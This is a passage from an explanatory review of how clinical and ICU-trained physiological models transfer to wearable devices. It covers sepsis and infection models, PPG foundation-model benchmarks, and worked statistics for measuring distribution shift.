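|---|---|---|
| Hospital, staff order tests when worried | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Home, no tests | Nobody has a test | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Home, a scheduled test for everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | Everybody has a test |

1. In the hospital, a model that ignores the lactate result and uses only the order has an AUROC of 0.80. It gives a risk of 31% to patients with an order and 2.7% to the rest.
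2. At home without tests, the model gives everyone a risk of 2.7%. It cannot rank them, so its AUROC is 0.5, and it predicts 27 cases where 100 occur.
3. If a monitoring company then adds a scheduled blood test for all its customers, the model raises everyone's risk to 31%, although nobody's health has changed.

This is concept shift, because the illness is equally common in all three settings. A real model would also use vital signs and lose only part of its accuracy. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses "clinical presence shift" to mean changes in when and what staff record, and studies one such shift within the ICU, between weekday and weekend admissions.

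Missing values also change meaning outside hospital. The absence of a lactate test is a mildly good sign in a hospital patient, so filling the gap with a normal value does little harm, but at home it is unrelated to the person's health.

Treatment is harder to interpret because it also changes the outcome. Doctors start antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so antibiotics in the record can indicate a higher risk of sepsis, but they also improve the patient's chance of survival. An ICU model estimates the risk of death for someone who receives intensive care, so a person at home with the same oxygen level and blood pressure might be in more danger than the model estimates. The absence of a vasopressor suggests that an ICU patient's circulation is adequate, but for a person at home it suggests only that nobody has prescribed one.

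### How much performance depends on staff decisions

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models received only administrative data and records of care-team activity. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that use the full record.

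The same article describes two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for hospital patients in general. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

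Yang and colleagues caution that an earlier cut-off also changes which patients and how many cases the test includes, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not show exactly how much staff judgement contributed. Still, a hospital test that uses only data from before staff react is more relevant to home use, where a model would usually have to work before any doctor has noticed a problem.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the patient's condition from the staff's measuring habits. He trained models on the first 48 hours of 7,762 ICU stays in Boston to predict death in hospital, then tested them on later Boston patients and on eICU. Each version added to the inputs of the one before, with these AUROCs:

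| Input | Later Boston patients | eICU, 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus severity, trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's condition helped in both places. Measurement patterns helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. However, models trained on eICU data did gain from them, and the gain carried over to Boston. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals with different practices makes these patterns more reliable.

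He also deleted measurements from the test records of models trained on eICU. When only a random quarter of the measurements remained, the version that used measurement patterns did worse than the version that didn't, although retraining on equally sparse records restored its advantage. Removing the last 12 hours of measurements hurt it more. These deletions are only a rough guide to home use, because all the patients were in an ICU for at least 48 hours, and no ICU measures patients the way a watch does, recording heart rate every minute but never lactate.

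### Sepsis in different departments of one hospital

How useful a measurement is can also depend on who the other patients are. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, analysed 203,755 patients at a hospital in Palma de Mallorca, where a specialist unit confirmed sepsis cases as they arose. They tested whether each of 61 measurements differed between episodes with and without sepsis.

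In the emergency department, 58 of the 61 variables differed significantly, compared with 23 in the ICU. Only lactate differed significantly in all nine departments studied. Temperature did in every department except the ICU, where heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure also showed no significant difference. Spectrum bias is one likely reason, since many ICU patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs. Small departments also need a larger difference to reach significance, so the counts exaggerate the contrast if the ICU supplied fewer episodes.

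The team then compared BIAlert, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), with other models and with bedside scores such as NEWS, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The AUROCs were:

| Department | BIAlert | Neural network | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.792 |
| Surgical wards | 0.945 | 0.885 | 0.617 |
| Other medical wards | 0.880 | 0.792 | 0.647 |
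| Intensive care | 0.857 | 0.586 | 0.459 |

The ICU result for BIAlert is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.945. Its reported sensitivity, specificity and share of true alarms imply that about three-quarters of the ICU test episodes involved sepsis, which leaves few episodes without sepsis for comparison. The model had an easier task in the emergency department, where it had to separate sepsis from everything else that brings people to hospital, including minor complaints.

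All these models were trained on data from the whole hospital, so the table does not show how an ICU-trained model performs on a ward. It does suggest that such a model might have problems there, because a sepsis model trained only in this ICU would probably give little weight to temperature or heart rate. Both help to identify sepsis in most other departments, and wearable devices can record them. Lactate was useful in every department, but it requires a blood test.

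### TOP-Net on a hospital ward

Direct tests of risk models outside the ICU appear to be rare. The two studies described here come closest, but neither reports how a model trained only on ICU patients performed elsewhere without adaptation.

The first is TOP-Net, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *TOP-Net Prediction Model*. It predicts the onset of tachycardia, which they defined as a heart rate above 100 beats a minute for 30 minutes, 130 for 20 minutes or 150 for 5 minutes. The network processes two hours of heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation forwards and backwards in time. It also receives the patient's age, sex, history of heart disease, type of admission and first care unit.

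The team trained TOP-Net on data from 5,699 patients in MIMIC-III. On held-out ICU patients, its AUROC was 0.856 two hours before onset and 0.796 six hours before. They then continued training the model (fine-tuning) on data from 259 patients who wore a sensor shirt on a cardiovascular ward in China. On that ward, its AUROC was 0.965 two hours before onset.

It is unclear whether ICU training contributed to the higher score on the ward, because the team reports no ward result for the original model or for the same network trained on ward patients alone. All five comparison models also scored higher on the ward than in the ICU, which suggests that tachycardia was easier to predict there. Leakage may also have raised the ward score. The 2,570 samples came from 259 patients, and the team does not report whether cross-validation kept each patient's samples together.

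The ward scores are also inconsistent with one another. With 270 positive and 2,300 negative samples, the reported sensitivity of 0.955 and specificity of 0.881 would mean that 49% of alarms were true, but the paper reports 68%. At least one of these figures is probably wrong.

The ward results therefore show that an ICU-trained model can work on one kind of ward after fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about healthy people, because 90% of the ward patients had a history of cardiovascular disease. The paper suggests using the model at home but reports no test there. At home, half an hour of jogging would count as tachycardia under the team's definition, and the network has no movement input to tell exercise from illness. "Type of admission" and "first care unit" would also have no meaning at home.

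### A hospital infection model on wearable data

The second test, reported in *An infection prediction model developed from inpatient data* (Feng, Mariani and colleagues, 2024), applied a pre-pandemic model for hospital-acquired infection to data from consumer wearables worn by US military personnel outside the hospital. Such a model would be most useful at the start of an epidemic, before anyone has wearable data from people with the new disease. Without adaptation, the model had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. After adaptation, its AUROC was 0.74, and it detected infections an average of two days before the diagnostic test.

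This model may have been trained on general-ward patients as well as ICU patients, so calling it ICU-trained would go too far. The preprint names two sources of hospital data, MIMIC-III and Banner Health, a hospital group. *Machine learning-based clinical decision support for infection risk prediction* (Feng, Noren and colleagues, 2023), published by the same research group a year earlier, describes a hospital infection model that used Banner records from both ICUs and general wards. Of that model's 293,109 patients, 63% came from Banner, 32% from eICU and 5% from MIMIC-III. Since eICU and MIMIC-III cover ICU patients, at least 37% of the total were in ICUs, and the true share could be much higher. The preprint may have used a different version, since it does not list eICU.

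The 2023 model uses boosted decision trees and had an AUROC of 0.88 one hour before doctors suspected an infection. A version retrained without laboratory results, which a watch cannot supply, reached 0.81. Even that version's labels depended on staff decisions, because the researchers dated suspicion from the first order for a microbiology culture or, at some hospitals, from the first antibiotic. They also excluded patients who had a culture but no infection diagnosis, and expected the model to have more trouble with such people. The model's sensitivity was highest for sepsis, at 0.70, and was 0.46 for urinary infections. A mild case of COVID-19 in a fit young soldier could be even harder to detect.

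An earlier study by the group gives some reasons why the direct transfer failed. Conroy, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI to aid military*, followed 9,381 US defence personnel and at first used a model built from hospital data. The hospital data recorded core body temperature, while the participants' smart rings measured skin temperature. Oxygen saturation helped to predict infection in hospital but was of limited use in the participants, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of consumer sensors and possibly to differences in how the two groups fall ill.

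A decision tree compares each input with fixed thresholds, so changing the sensor can remove a useful signal. Suppose a tree raises its estimate of infection risk when temperature exceeds 37.8 °C. A healthy wearer with a skin temperature of 34.5 °C and a feverish one with 36.1 °C both fall below the threshold, so the tree treats their temperatures alike.

For the adaptation, the preprint's team controlled for "contextual effects" and then applied a transformation learned from a small set of wearable data from healthy people. The transformation was unsupervised, so it needed no examples labelled as infected or uninfected. The abstract does not specify the contexts or the form of the transformation. In the 2022 study, Conroy and colleagues had used only data recorded during sleep, which removes most effects of exercise, and compared each person with their own earlier readings.

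One simple transformation of this type matches the average and spread of the two groups:

adapted reading = hospital mean + hospital SD × (reading − wearable mean) / wearable SD

SD is the standard deviation, taken from uninfected hospital patients and healthy wearers. If skin temperature in healthy wearers has a mean of 34.5 °C and an SD of 0.8 °C, the feverish wearer at 36.1 °C is two SDs above the mean. If core temperature in uninfected patients has a mean of 36.8 °C and an SD of 0.5 °C, the adapted reading is also two SDs above the mean, at 37.8 °C, which reaches the tree's threshold. The method assumes that a rise of two SDs means the same in both groups, which cannot be tested with data from healthy people.

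The improvement from 0.52 to 0.74 is good evidence that the hospital model had learned something about infection that also holds outside hospital, since the transformation used no data from infected wearers. It is less clear which change helped more, because the abstract reports only one result for both together. The abstract also omits the numbers of wearers and infections, so the precision of the 0.74 is unknown.

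Conroy and colleagues (2022) trained a model directly on wearable data, using 128 people with COVID-19 and 1,415 without, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. The difference between this and the preprint's 0.74 does not reliably show how much performance is lost by training on hospital data. The 2022 study excluded infected people without symptoms and uninfected people with symptoms, which made the two groups easier to separate, and the preprint may have selected its participants differently.

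The two-day lead may also overstate how early the warning comes, because it is counted back from a diagnostic test rather than from the first symptoms. Someone who gets tested three days after their first cough could receive the alarm a day after that cough, when they already feel ill. Even if the alarm came early enough to be useful, there would be many false alarms when few wearers are infected, as there are with atrial fibrillation detection.

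## Pre-training on hospital signals or on wearable signals

The models described so far learned from labelled examples, but a signal foundation model learns mostly without labels. Developers first pre-train a network on many unlabelled recordings, then use a small labelled dataset to teach it a particular task, such as estimating heart rate. Pre-training needs no reference standard, so the recordings can come from smartwatches as easily as from ICU monitors. Researchers can therefore use the same training method on both kinds of signal and see which produces a better model for wearable devices.

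### How a network learns without labels

Many of these models use contrastive learning. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that similar recordings get similar embeddings and dissimilar recordings get different ones. It compares one recording (the anchor) with a similar one (the positive) and several dissimilar ones (the negatives), and tries to reduce this loss:

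loss = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σ exp(s₋)) ]

Here s₊ is the scaled similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive, and s₋ is the scaled similarity between those of the anchor and each negative. If s₊ is 2 and two negatives each score 0, the loss is 0.24. If one of those negatives also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.76, and training pushes that negative's embedding away from the anchor's.

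The developers have to decide what counts as similar. PaPaGei, an openly available model, has two versions. PaPaGei-P treats recordings from the same person as similar, while PaPaGei-S relies on measurements of pulse shape. In *Pulse-PPG*, Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that would also work on noisy smartwatch signals, in which single pulses are hard to isolate. They first trained a small network to fill in a missing two-second stretch of a recording by finding matching shapes in the signal. This network's error in rebuilding one recording from another serves as the distance between the two. The main network learns embeddings that preserve the ranking of recordings by this distance.

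Linear probing measures what the network has learned. Researchers freeze the network, run labelled recordings through it and fit a simple formula to the embeddings, which in Pulse-PPG have 512 numbers:

prediction = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Only b and the weights w can change, so a good score means that the embedding z already contained the useful information in a form the probe could use. But the probe still learns from labelled data from people in the target dataset, so a good score does not show that a finished hospital model would work on smartwatch users without new labels.

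### Pulse-PPG on smartwatch and ICU signals

Saha and colleagues pre-trained Pulse-PPG twice, once on smartwatch recordings and once on clinical recordings. The smartwatch recordings came from 120 people in the United States who wore a watch for up to 100 days during daily life, and the team did not remove the noise. The clinical recordings were clean PPGs from the ICU patients in MIMIC-III.

The team also pre-trained PaPaGei-S on the smartwatch data and compared it with the released version. The released version's clinical data came only partly from intensive care, because it included MESA, a sleep study, as well as MIMIC-III.

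They then fitted linear probes for 11 tasks. The first six in the table use wrist devices and the other five use fingertip sensors. Heart rate and blood pressure are scored by MAE and the other tasks by F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most examples of a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. For the F1 tasks, the constant guess is the most common category.

| Task | Constant guess | Pulse-PPG, smartwatch | Pulse-PPG, ICU | PaPaGei-S, smartwatch | PaPaGei-S, clinical |
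|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate during daily activities (MAE) | 19.34 | 8.94 | 18.60 | 11.37 | 19.18 |
| Nine kinds of activity (F1) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stress in the laboratory (F1) | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Four mental states in the laboratory (F1) | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stress in daily life (F1) | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Moving or still in daily life (F1) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
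| Disordered breathing in sleeping children (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Systolic pressure, PPG-BP (MAE) | 17.21 | 13.62 | 14.60 | 14.49 | 13.99 |
| Diastolic pressure, PPG-BP (MAE) | 10.12 | 8.88 | 9.42 | 9.85 | 9.25 |
| Heart rate, PPG-BP (MAE) | 7.97 | 4.00 | 4.26 | 3.97 | 4.55 |
| Hypertension, PPG-BP (F1) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Pulse-PPG scored better on 10 of the 11 tasks when it was pre-trained on smartwatch data than when it was pre-trained on ICU data. The biggest difference was in estimating heart rate during daily activities, where the ICU version was barely more accurate than guessing the same value every time. The ICU version estimated the heart rate of seated clinic patients to within about 4 beats a minute, so movement probably caused its larger errors during daily activities.

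Some of the smartwatch version's other wins are less certain. In the laboratory stress test, the accuracies imply 73 one-minute test windows, or about two people's data, and the two versions differ by three windows. For the four mental states, the smartwatch version has a higher F1 but a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.85), so it would win 9 tasks instead of 10 if the count were based on AUROC. Its one loss is also uninformative. Saha and colleagues attribute it to participants taking their watches off at night, but the ICU version's AUROC was only 0.51, close to chance.

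PaPaGei-S did better with smartwatch pre-training on only 6 of the 11 tasks. These were five of the six wrist tasks and one of the five fingertip tasks. This pattern suggests that pre-training works best on signals similar to those in the target task, so smartwatch data may not be better for every purpose. Saha and colleagues suggest that PaPaGei's measurements of pulse shape transfer poorly between sensors and that their own learned distance is more flexible.

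The blood-pressure results also show how much fitting a probe to target labels can help. The ICU version's systolic error on PPG-BP was 14.60 mmHg, well below the error from a constant guess. Moulaeifard and colleagues applied their MIMIC-trained network to PPG-BP without fitting a probe, and its error was 35.66 mmHg. The networks and test samples differ, so the probe may not account for the whole difference.

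### Does the amount of data explain the gap?

The Pulse-PPG comparison did not match the quantity of data:

| | Smartwatch data | ICU data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 | 18,210 |
| Segments | 822,247 of four minutes | 151,738 of five minutes |
| Total signal | About 54,800 hours | About 12,600 hours |
| Average per person | 457 hours | 42 minutes |

The smartwatch version was pre-trained on over four times as much signal. Saha and colleagues used the same training settings for both versions, so if they included the number of passes through the data, the ICU version also had at most a quarter as many weight updates. Segment length is a less plausible explanation, since the ICU segments were a minute longer.

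The amount of pre-training data for PaPaGei was closer to that of the smartwatch data. *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 57,000 hours of signal for the released version of PaPaGei and 55,000 for the smartwatch data. Pre-training on the smartwatch data still gave better results on five of the six wrist tasks.

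Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *RAE-PPG*. They retrained Pulse-PPG on 1,337,278 four-minute windows from MIMIC-III and VitalDB, about 89,000 hours, which is more data than the released smartwatch version was trained on. They compared the two versions on 18 tasks, using signals from wrist devices, phones, exercise recordings and sleep studies. The hospital version did worse on 15 tasks, and on eight of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. No task had an interval that excluded zero in the hospital version's favour.

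A shortage of hospital data therefore does not explain Pulse-PPG's results, but the amount of signal per person might. Pulse-PPG learns partly by comparing recordings of one person at different times. Weeks of smartwatch recordings include rest, walking, work and exercise, while recordings of an ICU patient lying in bed vary much less, however many patients the dataset contains.

### Hospital signals with other training methods

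RAE-PPG is also a standalone model, pre-trained only on MIMIC-III and VitalDB. The network learns to predict 16 quantities that software calculates from each recording, such as pulse rate, pulse width, variability in the time between beats and signal quality. It does not use contrastive learning. Training starts with 10-second inputs, then uses 30-second and four-minute inputs, adding quantities that need a longer signal. Parts of the network trained on short inputs stay fixed during the later stages.

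Lee and colleagues also retrained PaPaGei on their hospital data. In the table, only the first column of results comes from smartwatch pre-training. (The Pulse-PPG scores differ from those above because the team chose different segments and test participants.)

| Task | Pulse-PPG, smartwatch | Pulse-PPG, hospital | PaPaGei-S, hospital | PaPaGei-P, hospital | RAE-PPG, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
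| Heart rate during daily activities (MAE) | 10.44 | 14.40 | 17.63 | 8.80 | 8.65 |
| Nine kinds of activity (F1) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Stress in the laboratory (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Atrial fibrillation, wearable device (AUROC) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Systolic pressure, exercise recordings (MAE) | 9.86 | 10.36 | 10.27 | 9.64 | 9.53 |

RAE-PPG scored better than the smartwatch version of Pulse-PPG on 17 of the 18 tasks, although it was trained only on patients in intensive care or surgery. The two versions of PaPaGei were trained on the same 11.35 million hospital windows and differ mainly in which windows are treated as similar during training. Yet PaPaGei-P's error for heart rate during daily activities was half that of PaPaGei-S.

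These scores are imprecise because the heart-rate, activity and stress tests each used only six people. For example, the 95% interval for RAE-PPG's heart-rate error runs from 6.31 to 11.18 beats a minute and overlaps the interval for the smartwatch Pulse-PPG. The team also had an interest in its own model's success, though it did not use test scores to tune the retraining of rival models.

Similarity to the target still mattered in these tests. Retraining on hospital signals improved PaPaGei-P on 14 of the 18 tasks. The three tasks on which it became clearly worse all came from MESA, a sleep study that was in the released version's pre-training data but not in the retrained version's.

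Zhou and colleagues reached a similar result with far less data. Their model, xMAE, learned from 9,400 hours of simultaneous ECG and PPG from about 2,400 ICU patients. Pre-training hides 80% to 90% of each ECG, and the network reconstructs the missing part with the help of the PPG. To do this well, it must learn how the timing of each pulse relates to the heartbeat that caused it. Afterwards, the PPG part of the network works alone, so the user needs no ECG.

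Zhou and colleagues tested xMAE on data from Samsung studies and a sleep dataset, recorded in laboratories and in daily life. xMAE beat the smartwatch version of Pulse-PPG on all eight tasks they compared, but often narrowly. The AUROC for extra heartbeats was 0.878 against 0.839, and the error in systolic blood pressure in daily life was 11.60 against 11.73 mmHg. For hypertension the AUROCs were 0.585 and 0.578, so neither model was much better than chance. In these comparisons, the method again made more difference than the data source. When the team pre-trained PaPaGei-P on the same ICU data as xMAE, it had an AUROC of 0.521 for hypertension in the laboratory, compared with 0.688 for xMAE.

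*A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), describes CARMEN, which was trained on signals from monitors in the operating rooms and ICUs of a hospital in Seoul. Its only test on a wearable device was estimating age in Aurora-BP. From ten seconds of PPG, CARMEN's error was 6.49 years, compared with 7.76 for Pulse-PPG and 8.01 for PaPaGei. CARMEN is about six times the size of Pulse-PPG, which may have helped. However, AnyPPG, a much smaller model that learns from paired ECG and PPG, had an error of 6.53 years.

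Other results are weaker evidence about wearables. In *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model on 3.41 million pairs of ECG and PPG segments from MIMIC-III and VitalDB. It separated normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and premature beats with an AUROC of 0.956 on a PPG dataset of only 876 samples. Its AUROC of 0.877 for hypertension was based on ECG and PPG together, using data from MIMIC-III, one of the pre-training sources.

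### A biological-age model in surgical patients

Transfer can also fail in the opposite direction, from volunteers to hospital patients. AI-PPG Age learned to estimate age from the pulses of 212,231 people in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. Brag (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, applied it to 906 surgical patients from VitalDB, aged 18 to 92. Its estimates all fell between 38 and 67. The average error was 11.50 years, barely below the 11.91 years from guessing the same age for every patient. At first, this looks like strong evidence that pre-training data should be similar to the data the model will be used on.

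Brag attributes this to population shift, since the model learned from healthy people in daily life, while anaesthesia and drugs had altered the patients' pulses. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it against other explanations.

The age range of the training data is one possible explanation for the model's errors. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, which is close to the range of the model's estimates. A network trained without any 25-year-olds or 90-year-olds is unlikely to predict those ages, even for a healthy person. About 35% of the surgical patients were under 40 or over 70. Reporting the error separately for patients aged 40 to 69 would show how much of it remains when the ages match the training data.

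Signal processing could also be responsible. AI-PPG Age takes a single averaged heartbeat as input, and Brag cut the beats from one peak to the next. If the original developers cut them from one low point to the next, every beat would reach the network shifted in time. Running the same code on healthy volunteers would test this.

Estimates can also be compressed without any shift, because a model with weakly informative inputs tends to predict values near the average. Brag's best model, which combined Pulse-PPG embeddings with body measurements and blood pressure, was trained on other patients from the same surgical group. Its average error was still 15.69 years for patients aged 20 to 40, compared with 5.59 years for those in their fifties.

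The failure was also mostly in the final step, where the model turns its features into an age. When Brag fitted a linear probe to AI-PPG Age's internal features, using surgical patients' ages, the error fell from 11.50 to 9.72 years, so the features still carried useful information about age under anaesthesia. The same kind of probe gave an error of 9.28 years for Pulse-PPG and 9.80 for PaPaGei-S. These gaps are about as large as the variation between test folds, so the three models are hard to rank. Brag attributes the general-purpose models' robustness to diverse pre-training data, but Pulse-PPG was pre-trained on data from a single study of 120 people.

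### Breadth, similarity or method

The number of people in the pre-training data explains little of the difference in performance between models. Pulse-PPG learned more useful features from 120 smartwatch wearers than from 18,210 ICU patients, and AI-PPG Age gained no clear advantage from the data of over 200,000 volunteers. Variety within each person's recordings may matter more, but none of these studies tested its effect separately.

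There is better support for pre-training on signals similar to the target signals, at least when the training method stays the same. Pre-training on smartwatch signals helped both Pulse-PPG and PaPaGei-S on wrist signals, and for Pulse-PPG, more hospital data did not make up the difference. The benefit depends on the method, however, since PaPaGei-P, RAE-PPG and xMAE learned features from hospital signals that worked at least as well on wearable tasks as the features Pulse-PPG learned from smartwatch signals.

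Training method therefore best explains the differences between models, and similarity best explains some of the differences within a model. A direct test would pre-train one version of RAE-PPG or PaPaGei-P on smartwatch data and another on the same amount of hospital data, from a similar number of people. If the smartwatch version still performed better, developers would have a reason to collect more smartwatch data. If not, they could keep pre-training on hospital archives and focus on collecting labelled recordings from the people who will wear the device, which every successful probe in these studies needed.

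## How distribution shift is measured

Researchers measure distribution shift to find out how much smartwatch recordings, for example, differ from ICU recordings, and whether the difference will make a model less accurate. What they can measure depends on the data they have from the target population. Signals alone are cheap to collect, and a health survey may provide the distribution of outcomes, such as how many people have high blood pressure. Signals paired with a reference standard for each person cost the most to collect, but researchers need them to test directly whether a model still works.

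### Comparing the inputs

The standardised mean difference expresses the gap between two averages in units of their typical spread:

d = (target mean − source mean) / √[(source SD² + target SD²) / 2]

Moulaeifard and colleagues report a mean age of 58.7 years (standard deviation [SD] 15.1) for the VitalDB patients in PulseDB. The mostly healthy BCG participants have a mean age of 34.2 (SD 14.5), which gives a standardised mean difference (d) of −1.65. For the clinic patients in PPG-BP, d is only −0.12. Yet the VitalDB-trained network did better than a constant guess on BCG and worse than one on PPG-BP, so similarity in age was a poor guide to how well the network transferred.

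Two groups can have the same mean but different spreads, and d is then zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic picks up such differences. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_source(x) − F_target(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of people with a value of x or less. If 30% of ICU patients and 75% of healthy people have a heart rate of 70 or below, and the gap is no wider at any other heart rate, D is 0.45.

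Both statistics, d and D, examine one variable at a time, so they miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose one group is exercising and another is receiving phenylephrine, and in each group half the people have a high heart rate and half have high blood pressure. The people with high blood pressure have a high heart rate in the exercising group but a low one in the phenylephrine group. Each variable still has the same distribution in both groups, so d and D are zero.

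Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = mean k(source, source) + mean k(target, target) − 2 × mean k(source, target)

k(a, b) = exp[−(distance between a and b)² / (2w²)]

If "high" and "low" are one unit apart and w is 1, two records that differ in one variable have a similarity of 0.607, and two that differ in both have a similarity of 0.368. Within each group, half the pairs are identical and half differ in both variables, so the mean similarity is 0.684. Every pair across the groups differs in exactly one variable, so the mean there is 0.607. MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.15, although the single-variable tests showed no difference. The value depends on w, which the researcher chooses, so MMDs from different studies are hard to compare.

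### Why harmless differences become significant

Researchers often report a p-value with these statistics. It is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if both groups came from the same population. For two groups of n independent records each, the test statistic for a difference in means is roughly:

z = d × √(n / 2)

Even if d stays the same, z grows with the sample. Take a difference of 0.3 beats a minute in heart rate, with an SD of 15, so that d is 0.02:

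| Records per group | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 400,000 | 8.94 | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |

A difference of 0.3 beats a minute would not make any model for healthy people fail. The last row is realistic, however, because the VitalDB training set of Moulaeifard and colleagues has 416,880 segments. These come from only 1,158 patients, and segments from one patient resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent will give a p-value that is too small even as a measure of statistical significance.

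In small samples, a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance*, a study of young canoeists, compared its training data with validation groups of 21, 44 and 38 athletes. It found no significant maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), even though the standardised difference in age was 1.01. In both small and large samples, the size of a difference, with an interval around it, is more informative than its p-value.

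### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

Another way to compare whole records, including raw waveforms, is to train a second model to guess which population each one came from:

1. Label every source record 0 and every target record 1, ignoring blood pressure or diagnosis.
2. Train a classifier on some of the people.
3. Calculate its AUROC on the others.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the groups apart, and an AUROC of 1 means it separated them completely. As with blood-pressure models, the same person must not appear in both the training and test data. In the *hDOS* comparison, age alone would nearly separate the groups.

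A high AUROC means that a classifier can tell two datasets apart, but it does not identify the cause of the difference. PulseDB's MIMIC segments and the Sensors dataset both come from ICU patients in the same archive, yet a classifier could probably separate them because they were processed differently. To measure physiological differences, researchers first have to give both sets of signals the same filter, length and sampling rate.

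The classifier can also take a model's internal features as input, which shows how much information about the source they retain. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a simple classifier to guess the hospital from such features. The hospital was much harder to guess after training designed to remove signs of local practice. With this training, AUROC for the clinical outcome at a hospital outside the training data was 2.3 points higher than with standard training.

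The classifier's probabilities also give each source record a weight:

w(x) = [P(target | x) / P(source | x)] × (number of source records / number of target records)

If the source and target groups are the same size, a record to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of coming from the target population gets a weight of 4. Under pure covariate shift, the weighted average of a model's errors on source patients estimates its error on target patients, without any target labels. This works only if the source contains people like those in the target, so weighting cannot make up for the absence of the athletes with slow heart rates whom Kolawole and colleagues' filter would have excluded.

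Checking an estimate of a model's error in a target population requires knowing the true error there. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulates outcomes for real patient characteristics from eICU hospitals, including one with younger patients and one with older ones, so the true error is known. With real outcomes, researchers could not assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both hospitals.

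### Comparing outcome frequencies

Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution is from another, in the units of the outcome. If the source histogram were piles of earth, EMD would be the least work needed to reshape them into the target histogram, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels.

Here are two invented groups, with systolic pressures rounded to the nearest 20 mmHg:

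| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ICU patients | Healthy people | ICU, cumulative | Healthy, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 120 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| 140 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 160 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

To turn the ICU histogram into the healthy one, move 10% of people from 100 to 120 mmHg, which costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 mmHg. Then move 10% from 160 to 120, which costs 0.1 × 40 = 4. The EMD is 6 mmHg. A general formula for a single outcome gives the same answer:

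EMD = bin width × sum of the cumulative gaps = 20 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 6 mmHg

The two means, 122 and 120 mmHg, are only 2 mmHg apart. The rest of the distance comes from the narrower spread of pressures in the healthy group.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can estimate the frequency in the target population from the model's own alarms. If the only change is label shift, the model keeps its sensitivity and specificity, and:

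prevalence = (share of people with an alarm − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an atrial fibrillation detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.95 raises alarms for 5.87% of a new population, the estimated prevalence is (0.0587 − 0.05) / 0.87, or 1%. If movement lowers the specificity to 0.93 while prevalence stays at 1%, alarms rise to 7.85% of people, and the formula, which still assumes a specificity of 0.95, gives a prevalence of 3.3%. When a condition is rare, a small unnoticed change in specificity can affect the alarm rate more than the condition itself does.

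### Does distance predict error?

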